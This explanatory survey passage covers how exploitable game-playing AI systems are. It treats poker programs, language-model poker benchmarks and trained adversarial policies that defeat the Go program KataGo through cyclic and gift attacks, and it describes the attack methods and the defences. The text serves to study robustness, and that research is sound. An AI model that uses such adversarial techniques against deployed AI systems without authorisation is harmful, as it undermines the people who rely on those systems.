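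A counter-strategy can also fail against its intended opponent if it relies on a poor model of that opponent. Johanson (2016) tested this in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, a doctoral thesis that reuses the earlier title, with a program similar to Orange, an overly aggressive player that was still close to an equilibrium. The test varied how heavily a counter-strategy relied on a model of this program, up to a full best response. Heavier reliance kept improving results against the model, but past a certain point it made results markedly worse against the program itself. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, relying more on the model made the counter-strategy win less and made it easier to exploit.

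### Choosing a response during play

One possible remedy is to prepare several responses and find out during the match which one works. Johanson built a team of four, aimed at PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and S2298. In each 1,000-hand match, a standard learning rule called UCB1 chose among them, favouring those with good results so far while still trying the others occasionally.

The team did better than CFR5 against A80, where it quickly identified the right response because that response won so much. Against the other three targets it did worse than CFR5, even though one member of the team was the right response each time, because finding that member meant playing hands with the other three, which hurt its results. The team also played two programs it had no response for, BluffBot and Monash BPP from the 2006 competition. It beat both, but by less than CFR5 did. Johanson and colleagues designed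 the restricted Nash response partly to limit how much each member of a team can lose while it is being tried out.

A strategy can also be trained against opponents who adapt. Davis (2015) trained one against an opponent that watched it for 10,000 hands, played a frequentist best response to what it had seen, and repeated this as the strategy changed. After long training, the strategy did slightly better against this kind of opponent than a near-equilibrium strategy did. But within the simplified game, a best response could still win more than one big blind per hand from it, which is worse than always folding. The strategy was still specialised, and an opponent with more data could beat it badly.

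Milder forms of exploitation can still be profitable when the field contains enough weak players. In one event of the 2007 computer poker competition, the organisers removed the bottom third of the field and ranked the rest by total winnings. The winner was a program that Darse Billings and Morgan Kan had designed to take more from weak opponents than ordinary near-equilibrium programs do. It lost to each of the next three finishers by 27 to 37 millibets per hand, but averaged 114 against the remaining field. The runner-up averaged 112, and the difference was not statistically significant. Before the organisers removed the weakest programs, the winner had averaged 233 and the runner-up 181, so most of the winner's lead came from opponents that the final ranking left out.

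### From programs to people

All the modelled opponents in the 2007 cross-table were programs. The results show that a best response to one opponent can do very badly against another, but they don't measure what a strategy tuned to people would lose to a machine, so that has to be inferred.

The mechanism gives some support for the inference because it works the same way for any modelled opponent. If people rarely bluff in some situation, a best response to people will fold too often there, and a program that bluffs at the equilibrium rate or more often can profit. The size of the loss is much harder to predict. A program's strategy can stay fixed for millions of hands, while a model of people usually has to combine many players with different habits. A response to that mixture might be less extreme than a response to A60, but it might also be based on less data, which would make it worse.

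Johanson describes a poker strategy that the Alberta group fitted to human players. From 2007 to 2009, the group's programs competed for play money on Poker Academy Online, a training website. In 2009 the group took about a million of these hands, modeled all the human players as a single opponent, and computed a counter-strategy. Their method was more cautious than frequentist best response because it relied on the model only where there were enough observations.

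The counter-strategy won 341 milli-big-blinds per hand from the site's visitors, with a margin of error of 59. Polaris 2008, the group's program for playing professionals, was available in another room at the same time and won 120. This was not a controlled comparison, since the two may have attracted different players, but the large gap suggests that tailoring a strategy to people in general can be very profitable even without a model of each person. The published results cover only its games against people, so they don't show how much it would have lost to a program.

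## Why winning matches does not show that a poker program is hard to beat

A match measures how much a program wins from the opponents it plays. Its exploitability is how much it would lose to the opponent that is worst for it, which may not have taken part. In rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium player only breaks even against someone who nearly always plays rock, so a match between them would not show that one strategy is safe and the other is terrible. Moravčík and colleagues use this example to explain why matches between programs are a poor guide to how close a strategy is to an equilibrium. They add that in limit hold'em, where researchers can calculate exploitability exactly, it has no discernible relationship to match results.

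No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, compared with about 10^14 in the limit game, so calculating exactly how beatable a program is would be impractical. Until 2016, developers compared no-limit programs by playing them against each other. Lisý and Bowling then found a method that needs little computation and can show that a program has large weaknesses.

### Local best response

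Their method, called local best response, plays ordinary hands against the strategy under test. It has one big advantage over a normal opponent, which is that it knows how likely the strategy is to take each action with any cards it might hold. It chooses its own actions as follows:

1. At the start of a hand, treat every pair of cards the opponent could hold as equally likely. A deck contains 1,326 pairs, and local best response rules out those that include its own cards.
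2. After each action by the opponent, multiply the probability of each pair by the probability that the strategy would take that action with it. Then rescale the results so that they add up to one. This is Bayes' rule.
3. Calculate the average profit from calling and from each bet under consideration, looking only one action ahead. The opponent may fold to a bet, but otherwise the calculation assumes that both players check or call until the end of the hand.
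4. Take the most profitable action, or fold if none makes a profit.

If the pot contains P and there is no bet to call, the estimated profit from betting an amount a is

fP + (1 − f)[w(P + a) − (1 − w)a],

where f is the probability that the opponent folds and w is the probability of winning if the opponent calls.

Suppose all the shared cards are on the table, the pot contains 4 big blinds, and the opponent is equally likely to hold a strong, middling or weak hand. The opponent checks 20% of its strong hands, 80% of its middling hands and all its weak hands. After a check, its hand therefore has a 10% chance of being strong, 40% of being middling and 50% of being weak. If local best response holds a hand that beats only the weak ones, checking wins the pot half the time and is worth 2 big blinds.

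A bluff of 4 big blinds may be worth more than checking. If the strategy folds everything except its strong hands, the bluff wins the pot 90% of the time and loses 4 big blinds otherwise, for an average gain of 3.2. If the strategy also calls with half its middling hands, the bluff is worth only 1.6, so local best response checks.

Local best response plays by the rules of poker, so the opponent that does best against the strategy must win at least as much as local best response does. Because the players take turns in each seat, the value of the game is zero. The average winnings of local best response are therefore a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability, apart from sampling error.

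The bound can be far too low. Against a player who always calls, local best response won 34 big blinds a hand when it could bet in every round, while the true best response wins 50. It fell short because it bet everything as soon as its chance of winning passed one half. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two rounds to bet, it won 49.

### What the method found in 2016

The three best no-limit programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition were Baby Tartanian8, Slumbot and Act1. In each match between them, the winning margin was less than 24 milli-big-blinds per hand. All three computed an approximate equilibrium for a simplified game that grouped similar cards together and allowed only a few bet sizes. If an opponent bet another amount, the program had to treat it as one of those sizes.

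Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot and Act1, which their developers could provide in time, and two older versions of Hyperborean. They also tested Full Cards, which didn't group cards but whose strategy included only two bet sizes, the pot and all of the player's chips. The table gives the winnings of local best response in milli-big-blinds per hand. Dashes mark combinations without a published result.

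| Options open to local best response | Rounds in which it used them | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call | All | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Fold or call | Last two | 1,006 | 608 | 496 | – | – |
| Fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Only bets in the program's simplified game | Last two | 4,743 | 4,789 | – | – | −536 |
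| 56 bet sizes | All | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 bet sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

All four programs that grouped cards lost more than 3,000 thousandths of a big blind (3 big blinds) per hand in at least one setting, over four times what a player loses by folding every hand. The programs had looked almost equal in competition, and their match results did not show that an opponent could win several big blinds per hand from any of them.

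Most of the losses came from grouping cards. The Hyperborean programs lost over 4,700 even when local best response used only bets from their own simplified game, so misreading unfamiliar bets could not have been the cause. Full Cards, by contrast, was weak against unfamiliar bets. It beat local best response when both used the bets it knew, but lost 2,403 per hand when local best response could choose from 56 sizes.

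Full Cards also shows that beating an opponent proves little about how safe a program is. It won 536 per hand from local best response, but a full best response using the same bets could have won 90 per hand from it.

Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but local best response's highest figure in the table is 4,020 against Slumbot and 3,302 against Act1. Matches probably did not reveal such large faults because the top programs followed fixed strategies and did not search for their opponents' mistakes. They also had no access to each other's strategies. An opponent in a real match would have to discover the faults from the hands it saw, so it would probably win much less than local best response did.

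### Matches against professionals

Polaris, a limit hold'em program from the University of Alberta, beat a team of professionals in 2008. Lisý and Bowling call this the first meaningful match in which a program beat professionals. Programs took longer to do the same at no-limit. The results of the main no-limit matches are below, in milli-big-blinds the program won per hand.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Result |
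|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico, 2015 | A team of professionals | 80,000 | −91 |
| DeepStack, 2016 | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | +486 |
| Libratus, 2017 | Four specialists in the two-player game, one at a time | 120,000 | +147 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | Five professionals at a six-player table | 10,000 | +48 |
| Pluribus, 2019 | One professional and five copies of Pluribus | 10,000 | +32 |

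The figures don't show which program is stronger. DeepStack won more than three times as much per hand as Libratus, but Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game. Even within the DeepStack study, the program's estimated win rate ranged from 70 to 1,009 against the ten players who finished 3,000 hands on time. Its strategy was the same throughout, so apart from sampling error, the range reflects how well each person played against it.

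Luck also has a large effect on such short matches. Moravčík and colleagues reduced it with a method called AIVAT, which estimates how much of each result came from the deal and from DeepStack's own random choices and subtracts that part. This cut the standard deviation by 85%. One player lost 2,144 per hand before the adjustment and 1,009 after it. The best performer, Martin Sturc, won 515 before the adjustment, but his adjusted result was a loss of 70, with a margin of error of 119.

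DeepStack also played against local best response. DeepStack calculates each decision during play, using its exact cards and the exact bets so far, instead of storing a strategy for a simplified game. A neural network estimates the value of positions beyond the point where the calculation stops. Local best response lost to DeepStack in all four main settings, by 383 to 775 milli-big-blinds per hand.

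Local best response easily found faults in the 2016 competition programs but did not find them in DeepStack. This is better evidence than the match results that DeepStack lacks those faults, but its exploitability is still unknown. Moravčík and colleagues conclude that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than those programs or finding its weaknesses takes a more sophisticated search.

### How Libratus repaired its strategy

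Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, played four professionals over 20 days. In the first two betting rounds, it mostly used a strategy computed before the match, called the blueprint. The blueprint covered many bet sizes but not all, so Libratus usually rounded other bets to the nearest size in the blueprint. The professionals could look for bet sizes that Libratus handled badly.

Each day, Libratus recorded which bet sizes its opponents used most in the first betting round. It picked common sizes that were far from any in the blueprint and computed responses to them overnight. It could then add the responses that were ready by morning.

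Libratus mostly made its repairs by computing approximate equilibrium play after the new bet, which would help against any opponent. Brown and Sandholm had decided against targeting the four professionals' mistakes because exploiting an opponent makes a program exploitable too. One type of repair assumed that opponents would keep using the new bet size, and Libratus relied on it only when the opponent did so most of the time.

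The professionals were thus helping to improve the program they were trying to beat. The win rate of 147 is an average over a series of slightly different strategies, the last of which had fewer gaps than the first. But the repairs covered only gaps that the players had probed with bets they made often enough for Libratus to detect.

Brown and Sandholm also point out that removing actions the blueprint takes only rarely can improve its match results while making it easier to exploit. This tends to help against programs that don't adjust, but it makes the strategy more predictable. With this and similar changes, the blueprint went from losing 8 milli-big-blinds per hand against Baby Tartanian8 to winning 18, although the margins of error overlap.

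The other example is recalculating the strategy for the rest of a hand during play. Earlier programs that did this assumed the opponent had been following the program's own blueprint. Brown and Sandholm call this method unsafe because an opponent can play differently. They tested it on small versions of poker in which they could calculate exploitability exactly. In one of them, the unsafe method raised exploitability from 41 to 397, while a safe method lowered it to 10. In another, the unsafe method did better, with an exploitability of 5.5 compared with 23 for the safe method.

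Researchers had known of safe methods for three years but had not used them in practice, because the safe methods did substantially worse in matches between programs. Developers relied on those match results and so favored a riskier method. Libratus used an improved safe method and beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

### Pluribus and games with more than two players

Exploitability is a less useful standard for six-player poker than for two-player poker. With six players, an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee its player the value of the game, and if each player computes an equilibrium separately, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm therefore made their goal to beat people consistently, including elite professionals. Their program, Pluribus, followed a fixed strategy it had learned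 through self-play and refined by searching during each hand.

Pluribus played five professionals at a time over 12 days and won 48 milli-big-blinds per hand, with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm suggest that its fairly steady results mean the professionals found no weakness they could exploit. This steadiness is weak evidence about what the professionals might have found with more time. Brown and Sandholm also note that programs for the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 beat top players, but that people learned to beat these programs with experience.

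### Language models against each other and against an equilibrium program

Two benchmarks from 2026 show how much a poker ranking can depend on the opponents. Both report results in big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had ten language models play each other at two-player no-limit hold'em. Each pair played 20,000 hands, playing every deal twice with the seats swapped. GPT-5.2 came first with 46.6 bb/100, followed by o3 with 29.7 and Grok 4 with 27.1.

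Grok 4 made a profit despite having a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, the weakest model, which lost 94.9 bb/100, about two-thirds of the losing models' combined losses. A model's results therefore depended heavily on how much it could win from one very weak player.

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, instead tested language models against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an equilibrium and doesn't adjust to its opponent. "GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal", the usual poker term for equilibrium play. Each model played 5,000 hands, and AIVAT reduced the effect of luck. All the models lost. The best was GPT-5.3, at −16 bb/100. Three models took part in both benchmarks:

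| Model | Against other language models (bb/100) | Against GTO Wizard AI (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | −60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | −22.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −30.1 |

Grok 4 had the best record of the three against language models and the worst against the equilibrium program, GTO Wizard AI. It lost to GTO Wizard AI at close to the 64.6 bb/100 lost by a simple program that folded whenever it could. The gap between Grok 4 and Opus 4.5 is clear in the GTO Wizard results, where the margins of error are about 15 and 10 bb/100. Their order in Game Arena is less certain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

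Grok 4's style may explain part of the reversal. When an opponent opened the betting with a raise, Grok 4 raised again 57% of the time, compared with 12% for Opus 4.5. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues say this worked mainly by exploiting weaker opponents. A player can profit by raising with bad hands if the other player folds too often, but a near-equilibrium program should not fold often enough to make this profitable.

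However, the two benchmarks differed in more than the opponent. Players started each hand with 100 big blinds in Game Arena and 200 against GTO Wizard AI, where a large mistake could therefore lose more chips. In Game Arena, a model could see all the earlier hands in a 100-hand session, including cards that would normally stay hidden, so it could learn an opponent's habits. Against GTO Wizard AI, it saw only the current hand.

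The instructions differed too. Game Arena told models to play an equilibrium strategy by default and depart from it only to exploit the opponent's tendencies. The GTO Wizard prompt told them to maximise their expected profit against a program that approximated an equilibrium. Provost and colleagues also ran Grok 4 at a high reasoning setting, while Game Arena used each provider's defaults. A proper test would change only the opponent.

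*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a test, although it used older models and only 100 games per pairing. In Leduc hold'em, a very small version of poker, GPT-4.1-mini won 41.5 and 60.5 chips from two programs that had learned by trial and error, but lost 24 chips to a program that approximated an equilibrium. GPT-4o won slightly less from the first two programs, 34 and 53 chips, but lost only 8 to the equilibrium program. The samples are too small to establish that the ranking of the two models reversed. But all eight language models lost to the equilibrium program, including some that beat other opponents.

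### Expected-value mistakes and frequency mistakes

A player's loss to GTO Wizard AI also doesn't reveal all of that player's weaknesses. Provost and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mistake. An expected-value mistake is taking an action that an equilibrium player would never take and that loses money against a perfect opponent. A frequency mistake is taking an action too often or too rarely when an equilibrium player would sometimes take it.

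In the earlier example, a player holds a hand that can beat only a bluff, and calling breaks even if one bet in six is a bluff. An equilibrium opponent bluffs exactly that often, so calling and folding both earn zero. A player who always folds therefore loses nothing against that opponent.

Always folding is a frequency mistake, because an opponent who noticed it could bluff with every weak hand and take the pot each time. Folding the best possible hand gives up a pot that a call would win, even against an opponent who never changes strategy, so it is an expected-value mistake.

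The same reasoning applies throughout the game. If an equilibrium player sometimes calls and sometimes folds with a particular hand, both actions must be equally profitable against the equilibrium opponent, or the player would gain by always choosing the better one. How often the player chooses each action doesn't affect their winnings against a fixed equilibrium strategy. It matters only if the opponent can change strategy to take advantage of it. GTO Wizard AI doesn't change its strategy, so the benchmark measures only expected-value mistakes.

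Language models make both expected-value and frequency mistakes. Some of their expected-value mistakes probably come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 was wrong about whether its two cards shared a suit in around 2% of hands, which can make a weak hand look worth playing. Its frequency mistakes were easier to see. When GTO Wizard AI opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else. An opponent who knew this could fold most hands whenever GPT-5.3 reraised. A program that learns from earlier hands, such as AlphaExploitem, might detect the pattern during play.

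Provost and colleagues suspect that the models are highly exploitable for this reason. GPT-5.3's loss of 16 bb/100 is a lower bound on its exploitability, as local best response's winnings are for other programs. Such a bound can be far below the true exploitability. GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot, the 2018 competition champion, by 19.4 bb/100, or 194 milli-big-blinds per hand, but local best response had won up to 4,020 milli-big-blinds per hand from the 2016 version, about twenty times as much.

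### PokerSkill

Language models can lose much less to GTO Wizard AI when they are given better guidance. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that interprets the situation for the model, so the model doesn't have to work everything out from the raw cards and bets. Ordinary code labels the strength of the hand, the type of shared cards and the pattern of betting, then selects relevant advice from a library written by experienced players.

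The code also gives each hand a budget for betting and another for calling. A middling hand might have enough to call one large bet but not three. The budgets shrink as the betting continues, and the code removes actions that exceed what is left. The language model chooses from the remaining actions. The results against GTO Wizard AI are below, in bb/100.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
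|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| PokerSkill's rules without a language model | – | −13.2 |

Following the rules alone, by always taking the first action on the list, did as well as GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt. Combining the two cut the loss by more than half, so GPT-5.5 added something beyond the rules. The evidence for Opus 4.7 is weaker, because its result with PokerSkill has a standard error of 6.4 and the apparent improvement could be chance.

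Li and colleagues point out that all three models with PokerSkill lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did, though they acknowledge that this comparison is indirect because the models didn't play Slumbot. The comparison also covers only expected-value mistakes. PokerSkill's advice includes how often to take each action before the shared cards appear, but GTO Wizard AI would not exploit a model's errors in those proportions. An opponent preparing specifically for PokerSkill could exploit those errors, and it could study the rules before playing because the code is public.

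## How trained adversaries beat superhuman Go programs

Local best response relies on shortcuts that suit poker, so it can't be used to find weaknesses in a Go program. Researchers have instead used adversarial policies, which are strategies trained to defeat one fixed agent, however well or badly they play against others. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversarial policies against KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. The best policy won over 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo should beat any human player, although the policy played ordinary Go at the level of a novice.

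### The rules that matter here

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is normally safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players call a group dead if its owner can no longer save it, even while its stones are still on the board.

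A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the rules in these experiments, players score a point for each of their stones and for each empty intersection that only their stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. People usually agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them, but here most dead stones still count unless the opponent has captured them. A superko rule forbids any move that repeats an earlier board position.

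### Training against a frozen copy

KataGo's neural network gives a probability for each possible next move in a position and estimates the chance of winning. KataGo then searches ahead through possible moves and replies. Search is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any person when it uses more than 128 visits.

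The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position, but their method did not use the numbers inside the network. This is called gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of a program has it. KataGo did not change during a game or learn from its losses. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

KataGo had trained through self-play, learning from the moves of both sides. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It started by playing at random and would have learned little from losing nearly every game to a strong opponent, so the researchers first matched it against an early, weak version of KataGo. When the adversary won often enough, they switched to a stronger version, and later they increased KataGo's search in steps up to 131,072 visits.

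The adversary also needed a different kind of search. Suppose a move sets a trap that wins if KataGo ignores it and loses if KataGo defends. An ordinary search chooses the opponent's best reply, which is to defend, so it scores the move as a loss. The adversary's search takes the reply from KataGo's own network. If the network ignores the trap nine times in ten, the search gives the move a 90% chance of winning. Like frequentist best response in poker, this search computes an approximate best response to a model of the opponent, but here the model is KataGo's own network.

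The adversary's model of KataGo is slightly wrong when KataGo searches, because searching finds defences that the network alone misses. An expert examined ten games that the adversary lost and found that in four of them the adversary could have captured the decisive group but let it escape. In some cases the adversary had delayed the capture because its model predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend.

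A more accurate version runs KataGo's search for every reply it considers, which multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Wang and colleagues tested it on five positions in which the adversary had blundered away a win against KataGo at a million visits. It found the right move in all five, but the simulated search it needed ranged from 10 to 100,000 visits.

Training the strongest adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days of computing on a single V100, a graphics chip used in data centres. Wang and colleagues put this at 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the share at 10%, based on a higher estimate of KataGo's training computing. The adversary played about a million training games, compared with 57 million for KataGo.

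### The attack based on passing

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary took one corner of the board and scattered stones through the rest, where KataGo was far stronger. By human standards, those scattered stones were dead and KataGo had won. But KataGo passed without capturing them, so the empty points around them did not count as its territory. The adversary then passed too, ending the game while it was ahead.

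Against KataGo without search, the method won 99.9% of games after only 20 days of computing on one V100 GPU. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted after its final move that it would win by about 134 points on average, but it lost by 86 points one move later.

Some people suggested that KataGo passed because it was following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play and that it had trained under these scoring rules more often than any others. The pass was therefore a real mistake, but it is weak evidence about how well KataGo understands the game, because a human referee would have awarded it the win.

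The attack was also easy to stop. It failed completely once KataGo searched with 32 visits per move. The researchers then added a rule that kept KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside territory it could not lose. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,600 test games even without search. But the rule also kept KataGo from passing in positions where whoever moves first loses stones and both players should leave the area alone. Another adversary learned to set up these positions.

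### The cyclic attack on the board

Wang and colleagues next trained an adversary against KataGo with the passing rule in place. It learned to capture a large ring-shaped group, a strategy they call the cyclic attack. When KataGo used 4,096 visits, the adversary won 95.7% of games with the rule and 97.3% without it, so the attack did not depend on the rule.

They describe one game in detail, with the adversary playing White and KataGo playing Black at 1,600 visits:

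1. White opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human player in its position would also have a large advantage.
2. At move 20, White starts building a small group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead. White's other moves stay near the edges, which leaves the centre to Black.
3. Black's stones surround the small white group and connect to each other on the far side, forming a ring.
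4. From move 74, White slowly surrounds the ring from outside. This takes more than 100 moves, and Black often plays elsewhere.
5. At move 189, White closes off the last escape. Black can no longer save the ring, and losing it costs Black the game.

Until move 189, Black could have saved the ring with a move that a player with only a few months' experience might find. A person could also defend by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

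KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of a game against the adversary. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, too late to prevent it. The adversary's estimates are less confident and change more gradually.

### Why KataGo misjudges the ring

David Wu, who created KataGo, has proposed an explanation. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to combine information from stones spread across the board by passing it along the group. In a ring-shaped group, the information can travel back to where it started. If the network doesn't track which liberties it has already counted, it may count them again. A ring with four liberties might then look as safe as a group with eight or twelve.

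Rings are rare in normal games, so self-play would seldom have corrected such an error. To test whether the ring shape itself was responsible, Wang and colleagues made tiny changes to positions. In one position, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but left the best moves the same and changed the score by at most a point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

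The network's activity on the two boards differed mainly in a few places in one of the later layers. Training KataGo on cyclic positions changed that activity in the same places. These tests are good evidence that rings cause the misjudgment, but they don't establish that the network is counting liberties twice.

### How much more search helps

The adversary used 600 visits per move, and giving it more did not help. The table shows its results as KataGo's search increased.

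| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search protects KataGo, but the benefit grows slowly and takes a lot of computation. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. In each of ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier adversary while using 1,600 visits, an expert identified the last position where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of those positions.

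Training the adversary further against deeper search made its traps harder to find. In games against the earlier adversary, KataGo's last chance to save the ring came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In games that the final adversary won against KataGo at 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and let it search each one for a billion visits, but it still chose a losing move in all five.

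These results put a lower bound on exploitability, as local best response does in poker. If the players alternate colours, perfect play by both sides gives each a 50% win rate. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's win rate against its worst opponent is at least 47 percentage points below the game's value.

### Other programs and an unaided human

The adversary also beat programs it had never played in training, though rarely. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other self-play programs, run at settings where they should beat the best human players. The adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies, so these opponents often played moves it had not predicted.

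Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the method from records of the adversary's games and used it without help from a computer. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was the top-ranked bot on the KGS Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. KataGo and Leela Zero also lost to Pelrine when they played at 100,000 visits.

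Other people have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so the weakness is common to many Go programs. The adversary wins few games against unfamiliar programs, probably because it relies on a detailed model of KataGo. A person who understands the attack can adjust when the opponent replies differently.

### Why a novice can beat the adversary

A strategy that beats KataGo can lose to players much weaker than KataGo. One of the researchers, a novice at Go, defeated both the passing and the cyclic adversary. The cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 games in a month on the KGS server and received a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's grade.

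The ordering is therefore non-transitive, since the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals would easily beat the adversary. A rating system that gives each player a single number can't represent this cycle, just as no ranking could represent the one among three programs in the 2006 poker competition. Wang and colleagues note that earlier research had led people to expect few such cycles among strong Go players.

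The researchers use non-transitivity to test whether they have found a specific weakness. If the adversary had also beaten professionals, it might simply have been a better Go player than KataGo. However, the adversary's search modelled its human opponents as KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model would have helped much, but they didn't test one.

A weak version of KataGo resisted the attack better than the strongest one. The expert who studied the games thinks this was partly luck. When the weak version was far ahead, it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. A stronger player doesn't waste moves like this, so it depends more on judging the danger correctly.

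### Training on hand-picked positions

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022, after an early version of the research appeared. Wu selected cyclic positions by hand, including pairs in which similar groups had different numbers of liberties, and had KataGo start about 0.08% of its self-play games from them. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against the new network at 1,600 visits.

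Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against defended networks, and its win rate rose to 47% at 4,096 visits. The extra training also made it more specialised, and its win rate against the undefended 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%.

Tseng and colleagues later trained a cyclic adversary that won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, and the adversary's win rate fell to 3% against the May 2024 network. Another adversary, which used a larger and longer ring, then won 75%.

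They also found the "gift attack", which doesn't involve a ring. *Beyond the Board* (2024), an illustrated account of the research, explains how it works. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. KataGo could normally capture one stone back, but here that would repeat an earlier position, which the superko rule forbids. The adversary then takes a key point and revives a group that had been dead.

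This attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo searched more. Wu also added examples of it to KataGo's training, and the attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network. KataGo's mistake was strange because its network's input includes which moves the superko rule forbids.

Pelrine beat the December 2023 network by hand when KataGo used a single visit per move. But *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that a human attacker must play more precisely as KataGo searches more. The defence may therefore have made KataGo safer against people than against newly trained programs.

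### Repeated rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried to prepare KataGo for attacks that nobody had yet found. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. While training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

In each round, KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against its current adversary. The next adversary usually found another form of the cyclic attack. Human players find these variations similar and about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned from one often did not carry over to the next. The last adversary won 59% of games against the final KataGo network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

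The researchers then trained a new adversary with only 5% of the computing used to train the final KataGo network. It won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the repeated training had made KataGo harder to attack when it searched deeply.

That protection made the network weaker in ordinary play. The undefended 2022 network won 66% of games against the final defended one when both used 4,096 visits.

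### Changing the network's architecture

KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information from nearby points. If this caused the problem with rings, a network that can directly relate distant parts of the board might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, a type of network that can do this. The program won two of three games against professionals, and the team estimates that it reaches the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

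The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the new transformer program at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, an adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness is therefore not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes it, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

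The table gives the results of the cyclic attacks on each defence. The last column compares the computation used to train the new adversary, including any networks it started from, with the computation used to train the program it attacked.

| Defended program | Win rate of an earlier adversary | New adversary at 4,096 visits | New adversary at 65,536 visits | Share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
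| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | About 3% | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | – | 78% | 467% |

The first column of results shows that each program had become nearly immune to an attack its developers could have tested, and that immunity would have been misleading evidence of safety. The column does not rank the defences, because the earlier adversaries faced different amounts of search. The transformer's figure of 467% is high partly because the program received little training. That result shows that the weakness exists, but not that finding it takes little compute.

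### Newer networks

In 2025, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* described a network that alternates transformer and convolutional layers. The network reduced an adversary program's success rate from 70% to 24% and also played ordinary Go better. A mixed design may help more than the pure transformer did. But KataGo's defended networks did even better against known attacks before new adversaries beat them, so a low success rate for one adversary doesn't prove that the vulnerability is gone.

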